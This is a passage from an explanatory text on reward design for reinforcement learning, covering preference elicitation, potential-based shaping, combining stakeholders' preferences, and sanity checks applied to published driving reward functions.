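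The number of questions needed is O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε. Here n is the number of weights, R is the size of the box that initially contains all the possible weights, and ε is the error that the designer will accept. The O means that the formula gives the rate of growth and omits a constant factor, so it can't be used to predict the exact number of questions. With five weights, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 500 and n log κ is about 45, using logarithms to base 2. Making the answer ten times more precise raises this to about 61, while doubling the number of weights to ten raises it to about 100. Extra outcome variables therefore add many more questions than extra precision does, which is another reason to drop the variables that aren't needed.

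Shi and Knox take this bound from existing methods for finding a point in a region by repeated cuts. These methods differ in how they define the region's middle. The simplest uses the distances to the region's edges, and Shi and Knox expect it to be good enough for a reward function with few terms. When answers are very expensive, they recommend a method designed to remove as much volume as possible with each cut.

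Inventing the trips lets the program ask exactly the question it needs, in round numbers. This works well for minutes and hard stops, but less well for collisions. A question that directly tests the shuttle's rate of 1,000 minutes per collision would compare a trip with a collision to a trip without one that takes almost 17 hours longer. The program can't scale the comparison down to a familiar size, because a trip can't include a fiftieth of a collision. A designer could instead ask people to compare one collision in a year of service with 1,000 minutes of delay spread over thousands of passengers that year. It is unclear whether people would answer that question the same way as the one about a single trip.

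### What nobody has tested

Shi and Knox's paper sets out a method, with a proof for the causal graph and bounds on the number of questions, but it includes no experiments or human participants. We therefore can't tell from it whether two groups who ask "why" about the same task reach similar objectives, whether people without training can draw a usable causal graph, or whether the people affected would accept the resulting weights.

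The method also relies on every answer being right. If a hard stop is really worth 2 minutes to the passenger, but they misread the first question and pick trip A, the program discards every rate above 1 minute, including the true one. The remaining questions concern rates below 1, so the passenger keeps answering that the hard stop is worse, and the estimate rises to 1 and stays there. A careful designer might notice that the later answers all went the same way, but the method has no check for this.

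Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers never conflict. Each question splits the weights that are still possible, so some weights will fit whichever answer the person gives. This also means the method can't detect when people contradict themselves or have preferences that no weighted sum could match. A designer could ask some questions twice, or hold a few questions back and see whether the finished weights predict the answers to them.

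*Residual Reward Models* (2025) asked five volunteers to compare pairs of animated robot clips, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy. If clumsiness isn't among the outcome variables, Shi and Knox's method would treat such a choice as evidence about the weights of the other variables and rule out the wrong weights.

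*CRED* (2026) also learns the weights of a linear reward from choices between trajectories, but it assumes only that people are more likely to choose the better one. A surprising answer therefore makes some weights less probable without ruling them out. The designer gets a probability distribution over the weights instead of the definite limits that Shi and Knox wanted.

Some experiments teach people what to value before asking for their preferences. Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) learned that a robot should keep a mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. They saw three trajectories that followed the correct reward, then answered 10 questions for each of two tasks, with each question depending on their earlier answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), subjects learned how many points each object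 and type of terrain was worth in a delivery game before they gave any preferences. These designs can show whether a method recovers a reward function that the researchers already know, but they don't ask people how much a collision or passing near a laptop should count.

### A trial run by language models

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill tested a similar approach. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), also chooses a few outcome variables and learns their weights from choices between made-up trajectories. It never runs the system the reward function is designed for, which matters if a bad trial run could hurt someone.

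In the first stage, two copies of Google's Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. They list what people might want from the task, keep the objectives that can be measured with the available data, and write each one as a short computer program. They also guess the lowest and highest total that each variable could reach over a run. For a pandemic, the variables might be the share of the population in a critical condition, the strictness of the lockdown, and hospital capacity.

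The second stage draws random totals from these ranges to create imagined trajectories. If the answers are assumed to be free of errors, EARS keeps every set of weights that fits them, much as Shi and Knox do. It then finds pairs of trajectories that these sets rank differently and picks the pair with the widest spread of scores. To make the choice easier, the two trajectories differ in at most two variables. An earlier method, from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, also used "what if?" questions, but it needed a model of the environment trained on recorded data. EARS needs no such model, so some of its imagined trajectories may be physically impossible.

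Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks from earlier research: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. For each task, EARS had to reproduce two target reward functions. They measured success with the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). The TAC is 1 if two reward functions rank trajectories in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

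For comparison, they asked Gemini 3 to write a reward function directly. In one test, both approaches received a very detailed description of the target, including its exchange rates. One pandemic description, for example, equated a rise of one percentage point in the share of people in a critical condition with the strictest level of lockdown. EARS used the description to have Gemini 3 choose between the imagined trajectories. The TAC scores were:

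| Target reward function | Asking for a reward directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly the patient's health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly financial cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

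A second test used a looser description, like one a careful official might write. On the health-focused insulin target, the score was 0.27 when the model wrote the reward directly and 0.85 with EARS. On the traffic target with safe distances, the score fell from 0.27 to −0.03 with EARS, which is no better than chance. All these figures are averages of only three runs, and some vary a lot between runs. For example, the 0.27 for insulin has a standard error of 0.29.

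I would trust the broad pattern more than any single score. When asked directly for a reward formula for the health-focused insulin target, a language model scored 0.16 with no description of the goal and 0.21 with the full description and its exchange rates. Apparently, having the right trade-offs in words wasn't enough for the model to write a formula that followed them. It did much better when it applied the same description to one choice at a time.

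The first stage, choosing outcome variables, matters too. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped it and ran the second stage on the simulators' raw data, the scores on the two insulin targets fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Many of the questions were then about differences unrelated to any objective.

That comparison used 2,000 choices per reward function, generated by a formula with random errors added. A person who took 20 seconds over each choice would need about 11 hours per reward function. The researchers derived the formula by translating the target reward into terms that apply to imagined trajectories, and they fitted this translation to the same trajectories on which they later scored the results. This may inflate the scores from formula-generated choices. It doesn't affect the scores in the table, where a language model made the choices.

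No human stakeholders took part. A language model played the stakeholder, wrote the descriptions and made all the choices except those determined by a formula. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that could never happen, and suggest a study with experts in each field.

A high TAC also means only that EARS copied its target well. Apart from a very large penalty for death, the cost-focused insulin target subtracts 0.32 for each unit of insulin and about 0.13 for each reading of dangerously low blood sugar. EARS reproduced this target with a TAC of 0.95, but a patient could object that avoiding a dangerous reading should be worth more than 0.4 units of insulin.

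### Keeping training hints out of the reward

A system that receives no reward until it reaches its destination may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so engineers often add hints in the form of extra rewards and penalties, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used it, and another two arguably did. The hints included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles and steering straight, and a penalty for changing lanes. These hints are usually sound, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from doing so when a nearby pedestrian starts behaving unpredictably.

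Knox and colleagues sum up the standard textbooks' advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the system could reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers add 0.5 to the score for every kilometre driven, to get the shuttle moving. At its usual speed, a kilometre takes 2 minutes, which subtracts 0.2, so each kilometre now adds a net 0.3. Driving the 10 km route and arriving scores 13: 10 for arriving, minus 2 for time, plus 5 for distance. If the shuttle instead drives in circles, its score passes 13 after about 43 km, or nearly an hour and a half, and keeps rising as long as it doesn't arrive.

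Even if something prevents the circling, the bonus makes the shuttle more likely to risk a crash. Assuming again that any collision happens halfway, the original reward favours setting off if the chance of a collision is below about 7.3%. The bonus, which the engineers added to speed up training, raises that limit to about 11.7%.

A smaller bonus of 0.1 per kilometre would stop the circling, because each kilometre's time penalty would exceed its bonus, but it could still change the route. Suppose a 10 km route takes 20 minutes and a 16 km route takes 22. Under the original reward, the shorter route scores higher, by 8 to 7.8. With the bonus, the longer route scores higher, by 9.4 to 9, so passengers would arrive later because of a term that was not meant to affect route choice.

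The safe alternative is potential-based shaping. The engineers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that reflects how promising the state is. When the shuttle moves from state s to state s', it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The shuttle's rewards are not discounted, so γ is 1 and the extra reward is the rise in potential. Let the potential be −0.5 for each kilometre still to go, and 0 once the trip has ended for any reason. At the start, 10 km from the destination, it is −5. The extra reward still guides the shuttle towards its destination, because each kilometre of progress adds 0.5 and each kilometre in the wrong direction subtracts 0.5. Driving in a full circle adds nothing overall.

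Over a whole trip, the gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the difference between the final and starting potentials, which is 0 − (−5) = 5 for every finished trajectory. A shuttle that crashes halfway has gained 2.5 by then and gains the other 2.5 when the trip ends, while one that does not leave gains all 5 in a single step.

| Trajectory | Original return | With 0.5 per km driven | With potential-based shaping |
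|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the trip in 20 minutes | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Drives 50 km in circles, then completes the trip | −2 | 28 | 3 |
| Refuses the trip | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Collides halfway | −101 | −98.5 | −96 |

The last column is the original return plus 5 in every row, so the order of the trajectories and the gaps between them are unchanged, and the limit on the chance of a collision is still about 7.3%. For this to hold, the potential must be 0 at every ending. If refusing the trip left it at −5, refusals would gain nothing while completed trips gained 5, and the shuttle would again accept too much risk.

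*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that shaping of this form never changes which policy is best, and links some well-known shaping failures to rewards of other forms. It also shows that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. The bonus of 0.5 per kilometre driven is an example. It can't be written as a difference in potential, because a shuttle that drives in a circle returns to the same state, and so to the same potential, but has still earned a bonus.

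Shi and Knox allow designers to add shaping terms when the chosen outcomes give too little to learn from. Writing those terms as potentials would keep them from altering the weights that people's answers supported. But this guarantee applies only to the best policy. A shuttle that stops learning early may drive differently under different shaping terms, so someone still has to check how it behaves.

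## Setting weights when stakeholders disagree

The "would you rather" method finds one person's weights. If a commuter's answers make a hard stop worth 2 minutes and a frail passenger's make it worth 20, asking them more questions won't settle which figure the shuttle should use. Somebody has to combine the two views or choose between them, and whoever loses out will want to know why.

Suppose a town's driverless shuttles serve commuters, students and hospital patients. The operator can run them in three ways, and each group has scored each option from 0 to 10.

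| Policy | Commuters | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast service on the main roads | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B: shuttles spread evenly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: hospital trips first | 3 | 3 | 10 |

### What each approach asks people to accept

The operator could multiply each group's score by a weight and add up the results. This requires people to accept that a large enough gain for one group makes up for any loss to another. In this example, A wins if commuters and students together hold more than about 77% of the weight, and C wins if they hold less. No set of weights selects B. An operator who kept adjusting the weights would see the service jump from A to C and might conclude that there was no option between them.

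*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) objects to leaving such weights to engineers. In one example, a reservoir has to supply electricity and irrigation without flooding the town. An engineer who sets the three weights has to guess both what the government wants and how the weights will affect the result, since doubling the weight on electricity needn't double the electricity produced. The paper also cites two studies of a controller for a vehicle clutch. The first got acceptable results with a single hand-made reward, and the second found better controllers by comparing several ways of trading speed against smoothness.

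Another option is to set a hard limit, such as at most one collision in 10,000 trips, and make the shuttle as fast as possible within it. People have to accept that no time saving justifies exceeding the limit, and that the operator has no reason to do better than it. A limit still implies an exchange rate between collisions and time. Suppose slower driving would cut collisions to one in 20,000 trips and add half a minute to each trip. Over 20,000 trips, this would prevent one collision and add 10,000 minutes of travel time. An operator who keeps the looser limit has decided that preventing a collision isn't worth that much time.

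A strict order of priority suits people who think that no amount of saved time could offset an injury. The system first makes collisions as rare as possible and considers time only to break ties. Applied literally, this rule keeps the shuttle parked, because that is when it is least likely to drive into anything. Hayes and colleagues describe a remedy called slack, which lets the system accept a slightly worse result on the first objective to improve the second. If the slack is one collision in 10,000 trips, the result is the hard limit again, and someone still has to justify that number.

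### Choosing after seeing the consequences

The operator could also put off choosing weights and show people what is possible. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set. A, B and C all belong to it, but a policy that scored 3 for every group would not, because B dominates it.

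Hayes and colleagues recommend starting with what is already known about people's preferences and deciding whether the system may choose at random between policies. The designer then works out which policies could be best for somebody, picks an algorithm that finds them, and gives people a way to choose among them. The early steps affect which policies people see. For example, if the designer assumes that all preferences are weighted sums, the algorithm can skip B, and the people choosing won't know that it was available.

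For the reservoir, a local council would choose from the set after hearing from farmers, residents and businesses. People who see the consequences may also notice that an outcome is missing. In another of the guide's examples, a traffic system treats pollution as one objective until somebody notices on a map that levels are high around a school. The designers then split it into one objective for the whole area and one for sensitive places.

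With this approach, people must understand the options and accept that the set doesn't determine which one to choose. Somebody still has to choose, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) gives that role to a decision-maker or social planner who follows stakeholders' priorities. To show the trade-offs, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a fairness weight that runs from 0 to 1. Each setting produces a policy with a known level of fairness and a known loss to the decision-maker, so both sides can see how much of one they must give up for the other. This is easy to understand, but no choice of weights would select B in the shuttle example.

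Policies with similar scores can also behave differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) describes a test environment in which neighbouring policies in the Pareto set have similar scores, although one always heads left and the other always heads right. Two shuttle policies could have almost the same average trip time and collision rate but send traffic down different residential streets, so residents would need to see the routes as well as the averages. The untrained people in Rani and colleagues' study who chose well from videos had only three to compare, whereas a real Pareto set can contain far more policies.

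### Three rules and three winners

If the groups vote, A wins two to one. The operator can say that every group had an equal vote and that nobody had to measure how strongly anyone felt. The patients can reply that the vote left out strength of feeling, since A leaves them with nothing in order to give the other groups 2 points more than B does.

A rule that protects the worst-off group picks B, because B's lowest score is 4, compared with 3 for C and 0 for A. The rule can be defended on the grounds that no group has to put up with a very bad service for the sake of the others. But choosing B over C lowers the patients' score by 6 points and raises the commuters' and students' scores by only 1 point each.

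Choosing the option with the highest total means choosing C, which has 16 points against 12 for each of the others. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to any of the three groups would expect the best score from C. But commuters and students get half the score they would get under A, and nobody compensates them.

B is also worse for every group than running A and C on alternate days, which would give average scores of 4.5, 4.5 and 5. Hayes and colleagues point out that a mixture of policies can beat any single policy in this way, but that a mixture isn't always acceptable. A bus timetable can vary from day to day, but patients would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random. A good average also does little for a patient who has only one hospital appointment.

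Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a short list of policies that covers many rules at once. They use a family of averages called generalized p-means:

M = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n groups. At p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks policies by their total scores. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of their scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. For every p in this range, Kim and colleagues' list contains a policy that comes within a chosen factor of the best possible score.

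For the shuttles, C is best when p is above about −0.8 and B is best below that, so a list of two policies covers the whole family. With this list, a council would not have to argue over the exact value of p. But the list leaves out A, the favourite of two of the three groups, because no p-mean in this range selects it. A council that receives such a list should know which rules the analysts considered.

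### Why totals need a common scale

The total means something only if a point for a patient is worth as much as a point for a commuter. Suppose the patients had used a scale from 0 to 5, which halves all their scores, or one from 10 to 20, which adds 10 to each. Their order of preference and the relative gaps between the policies stay the same, but the winners change:

| Rule | Original scores | Patients' scores halved | 10 added to patients' scores |
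|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A | A |
| Best for the worst-off group | B | C | A |
| Highest total | C | A | C |
| Highest product | C | C | A |

Only the vote is unaffected by the scale of each person's rewards. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain in *Policy Aggregation* why this matters for reward functions. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged, so observers who infer a reward function from someone's behaviour can't tell which scale is right. Yet the scale can decide whose wishes prevail when everyone's rewards are added up. Reward models have a related problem, because a group that answers consistently would count for more in a total than a group that hesitates, even if both care equally.

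Rescaling each group's scores so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1 treats the step from worst to best as equally important for every group. The totals are then 2 for A, about 1.07 for B and 1 for C, so A wins. Equal treatment is hard to defend if commuters would lose ten minutes and patients would miss their dialysis. Putting the groups on a common scale requires a judgement about how much each has at stake, and an operator that relies on totals has to make that judgement openly.

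### Combining policies instead of rewards

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the common scale by using only each person's ranking of policies. There are far too many policies to list, so they describe each one by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The possible descriptions form a many-sided solid. They measure how highly a person ranks a policy by the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

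Several voting rules can be adapted to use the share of other policies that a policy beats in each person's ranking. A version of the Borda count adds up these shares across people and picks the policy with the highest total. With approval voting, a person approves of any policy that beats, say, 80% of the others. The proportional veto core gives a group blocking power in line with its size, so 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of policies to it.

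Their most useful guarantee concerns quantile fairness, which means everyone prefers the chosen policy to at least a given share of all policies. Some policy always achieves a share of 1/e, or about 37%, for every person, however many people there are. The proof relies on the fact that any flat cut through the solid's centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each person's reward function makes such a cut, with the policies they consider better than the central one on one side and those they consider worse on the other. The central policy is rarely a good choice, because it is the same whatever people want. The algorithm therefore searches for the highest share that some policy can give everyone.

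The researchers tested these rules in a simulation of five warehouses, where an inspector could visit only one at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses and lost points when something went wrong there. The table shows the Gini index, a measure of inequality in which 0 means everyone did equally well relative to their own best and worst possible results.

| Rule | 5 people, one warehouse each | 10 people, random sets of warehouses |
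|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Best for the worst-off person | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Approval, beating 90% of policies | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The highest-total rule almost ignored one of the five people. But the experiment favoured rules that ignore scale, because the researchers scaled people's penalties differently, by a factor of up to 20, and then treated those differences as meaningless when they measured inequality. If one person's penalty were 20 times larger because an incident would poison her children, ignoring the difference would be a mistake.

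A patient may also not be impressed to hear that the chosen policy beats 80% of all possible policies, since most of those are bad. Still, the guarantee lets an operator tell each person something definite, which a weighted total does not.

### Allocating calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them each week to encourage them. There are far more women than the workers can call, so the organisation uses an algorithm to decide whom to call. It classes each woman as engaged or not, estimates how a call would change her chance of being engaged, and selects the calls that should raise engagement most. Its usual reward is 1 for each engaged woman, whoever she is.

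Health workers may want to put certain groups first. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets them state a priority in plain English. Google's Gemini Pro then writes and revises reward functions in rounds, much as in the searches for simulated robots. It picks the best one in each round by comparing how the simulated calls would spread engagement across age, income and other groups.

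The researchers tested 16 requests in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. They used a scale on which random calls score 0 and a reward function written by people to match the request scores 1. DLM averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the usual reward. However, a high average is weak evidence that the weights are right. For a request to favour older mothers, the human-written reward made an engaged woman in the oldest group count 21 times as much as any other, while one of DLM's versions made her count 1.2 times as much. DLM also did poorly on vague requests, such as one about "technically challenged" mothers. The human-written version favoured women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone, but DLM's first attempt also included illiterate women and those who took calls in the evening.

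A single request can also contain conflicting priorities. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that when a request named two groups, DLM sometimes strongly favoured one of them, or picked a reward function when another candidate was better for both. In their method, the language model therefore still writes 20 candidate reward functions, but a separate program chooses among them. The program scores each candidate on each priority and combines the scores by a rule the user selects: the highest total, the highest product or the best result for the lower-scoring priority. In the stronger version, the scores come from simulating the calls. In a version that needs less computation, a language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5.

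The tests simulated 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The 12 requests each named two groups by age, income or education, such as low-income women and older women. Verma and colleagues measured how much each group's engagement changed compared with the usual reward. They first counted only the most extreme bracket as "low" or "high", then repeated the analysis with the three most extreme brackets. These are the results with simulated scores, using ARMMAN's data:

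| Selection method | Sum of both groups' changes, one bracket | Smaller change, one bracket | Sum of both groups' changes, three brackets | Smaller change, three brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | +6.2% | −5.3% | −8.7% | −7.7% |
| Highest total | +21.5% | +2.2% | −3.4% | −4.4% |
| Highest product | +20.6% | +2.1% | −4.4% | −4.9% |
| Best for the lower-scoring priority | +11.5% | +2.1% | −0.4% | −2.0% |

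All three rules beat DLM on every measure. Under the narrow definition, though, the rule meant to protect the lower-scoring priority produced about half the combined gain of choosing the highest total, and it did no better for the group that gained less. That rule looks better under the wide definition, but there the named groups lost engagement overall under every method. So how "low income" is defined can matter more than the rule for combining priorities. A woman in the third-lowest bracket might reasonably think that a policy for low-income mothers was meant to help her.

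Favouring some women also affects others. In one run, a request to favour low-income women reduced engagement among highly educated women, which the user might never have noticed. Users can ask the system to keep engagement steady across the features they haven't mentioned. This cut the unintended shifts by about two-thirds, from 0.316 to 0.099 on the paper's measure, and the named groups still gained. However, total engagement fell by 5.4% with the highest-total rule. Adding total engagement as another priority reduced the loss to 3.9%.

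Neither study changed the calls that mothers received. *Balancing Act* also had to invent much of its test data on how women respond to calls, because real calls were too rare to give reliable estimates. The results support taking the final choice away from the language model, but they don't show that any of these rewards would help the women they target.

### Who gets a say

*Balancing Act* describes the priorities in a request as voters and the reward functions as candidates, but one user both writes the request and picks the voting rule. Hayes and colleagues object more generally to treating objectives as people, because voting rules are meant to balance the interests of different individuals. When "help low-income mothers" and "help older mothers" are treated as voters, neither group of mothers actually votes. Verma and colleagues say their system could be extended to requests from several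 users, and Behari and colleagues call for participatory design and democratic criteria for allocating resources. But the mothers took no part in setting the weights in these experiments.

A formal rule can make it hard to see that a group was left out. Suppose the shuttle operator never asks the patients. A is then the best policy for both remaining groups, so it wins the vote, has the highest total and does most for the worst-off group. B and C drop out of the Pareto set, so a council looking at that set would see only A. The operator could truthfully report that the stakeholders it asked were unanimous and that every rule gave the same answer.

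How the operator divides people into groups matters too. If it counts commuters and students as one group of regular riders, the vote between A and C is tied at one each. If it then counts inpatients and outpatients separately, C wins by two to one, although nobody's preferences have changed. The tests by Verma and colleagues could weigh only age, income and education, so they could not give separate priority to women who miss messages because they share their husbands' phones. To defend its weights, an operator has to explain which rule it used, how it drew up the list of groups and who spoke for each one.

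## Checking a reward function before training

Once the operator has chosen a rule for combining people's views, designers can find many mistakes in the resulting formula by working out how it scores a few trajectories. Training a policy on the formula is a slower test, and if the policy behaves badly, either the formula or the learning algorithm could be at fault.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. Most need only the function's written formula, some arithmetic and a view about what people want.

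| Check | Question to ask | A failure is | The shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does any term reward a way of driving, with no guarantee that it does no harm? | A fault | Passes: every term measures an outcome |
| Preference order | Do people clearly prefer a trajectory that scores lower? | A fault | Passes for arriving, refusing and crashing |
| Risk tolerance | Does the reward favour a gamble that people would refuse? | A fault | Fails, as shown below |
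| Learnable loopholes | Does a trained policy behave badly in a way that the reward encourages? | A fault | Unknown before training |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something people care about? | A warning | Fails: it ignores close passes to cyclists |
| Redundant outcomes | Do two terms measure the same thing? | A warning | Passes |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the numbers to improve training results? | A warning | Depends on how the operator chose them |
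| Incomplete description | Is the reward, discount factor, step length or ending rule missing? | A warning | Fails: nobody has stated the step length |

A warning may be harmless. A reward that ignores brake wear may be fine if it penalises hard stops, and a team that tuned its weights by trial and error may have found good ones. Unsafe shaping is the least clear-cut of the faults, because a hint without a guarantee might do no harm. Designers can pass the shaping check by using a method with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or by arguing persuasively that their hints are safe.

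Redundant terms can be hard to fix. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the vehicle counts twice in a crash. But the designer can't delete either term, because collisions also injure people and repair costs also arise from ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the vehicle. The designer can then drop the penalty for vehicle damage, which the repair term already covers.

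Testing the preference order on some unusual trajectories can reveal faults. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that meets an obstacle blocking its path. If the reward penalises lack of progress, the penalty for a long enough wait exceeds the penalty for a crash, so the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle. The shuttle's reward function has a milder form of this fault. The penalty is 0.1 a minute for waiting behind a fallen tree and 100 for hitting it, so hitting it scores higher if the road will be blocked for more than about 17 hours. If the time penalty were 2 a minute, hitting the tree would score higher for any blockage longer than 50 minutes.

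### What the checks found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from more specialised ones. They studied ten of the papers in detail, and had to write to the papers' authors for nine of the ten because the problem descriptions were incomplete.

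Of the 13 papers that clearly used shaping, eight were among these ten. None of those eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of the two, about a racing game, reported that the cars missed the best route partly because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which the reward encouraged.

Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

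The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives a car that can't drive well no reason to stay parked. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route therefore finishes with about 500 points, while a parked car gets none. The designers may not have noticed this because a crash still scores worse than a completed trip, so a car that can already drive well has a reason to avoid crashing.

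These results describe research from 2020 and earlier, and one of the seven rewards was for the racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road-safety standards. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues also covers newer work, although it includes several of the same papers. They found that most papers just added up their terms, nine left out comfort, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context. They didn't repeat the crash test, so we can't tell from the review whether the proportion of faulty rewards has fallen. They found no framework for validating reward functions apart from these eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. That criticism is fair for the search for loopholes, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few minutes.

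### How much risk a reward function accepts

Knox's example of a ride with a one-in-ten chance of a crash showed that a reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, a designer looks for the indifference point, which is the probability of success p at which the gamble and the safe option score the same:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

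With the shuttle's returns of 8, −101 and 0, this becomes

8p − 101(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 101/109 ≈ 0.927

This matches the earlier limit of about 7.3% on the chance of a collision. At the indifference point, the shuttle completes p/(1 − p), or about 12.6, trips for each crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash makes 13.1 trips of 10 km, or one collision every 131 km. A shuttle that made 14 trips a day and crashed on one of them would score higher than one that stayed in the depot.

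The same calculation shows how large the penalty would have to be for a stricter limit:

| Collision penalty | Highest chance of a collision at which the shuttle sets off | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 14 | 131 km |
| 1,000 | 1 in 126 | 1,256 km |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,251 | 12,506 km |
| 800,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 km |

An operator that will tolerate only one collision per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of about 800,000. The penalty of 1,000 that the resident wanted would still allow a crash every 1,256 km, which is probably more often than she expected.

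At a penalty of 800,000, one collision is as bad as 8 million minutes, or about 15 years, on the road. Converting the penalty into money is one way to check whether it is as extreme as it sounds. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in a currency, and note that government agencies already do this for small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth $18. The shuttle loses 0.1 points a minute, so a point is worth $3. A penalty of 100 is then equivalent to $300, less than many bumper repairs cost, and a penalty of 800,000 is equivalent to $2.4 million. The larger figure is easier to defend if some collisions kill people.

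That penalty is too large for a scraped door, though. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise the common practice of giving every collision the same penalty, whatever its severity. One of the papers in both reviews instead used a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 for a collision at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s. With a formula like this, the designer can at least explain why one collision gets a larger penalty than another.

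That reward function was also the strictest that Knox and colleagues tested. They compared nine published reward functions with rough estimates of how often American drivers have police-recorded crashes. The most dangerous driver they considered was a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose risk they estimated at 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. Seven of the reward functions gave crashing a higher score than staying parked, so they set no limit on how often a policy could crash. The strictest would allow a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

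The comparison is crude because the strictest reward was for trips of about 40 metres, and police records miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count. But these problems are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

Some engineers would object that a very large penalty stops the system from learning. An untrained shuttle might crash on half its trips. With a penalty of 100, setting off would then have an expected return of 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 101 = −46.5, so the shuttle would correctly learn to refuse every trip and would never get any practice. A penalty of 800,000 would make the expected return even lower.

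Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with the training method, and that designers should solve it there. The true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't change with the learner's skill. Designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. At a penalty of 5, the shuttle that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, so it keeps practising. By the end of training, the penalty has reached its true value, so the earlier leniency doesn't affect which policy is best. This answers the objection in principle, but in 2021 the researchers listed a practical demonstration as future work.

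### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

An indifference point tests a single kind of choice. The trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to compare two reward functions, can also compare a reward function with a person's views across many choices. The person ranks several trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the designer ranks the same ones by their expected returns. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines the TAC as a standard rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b:

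TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

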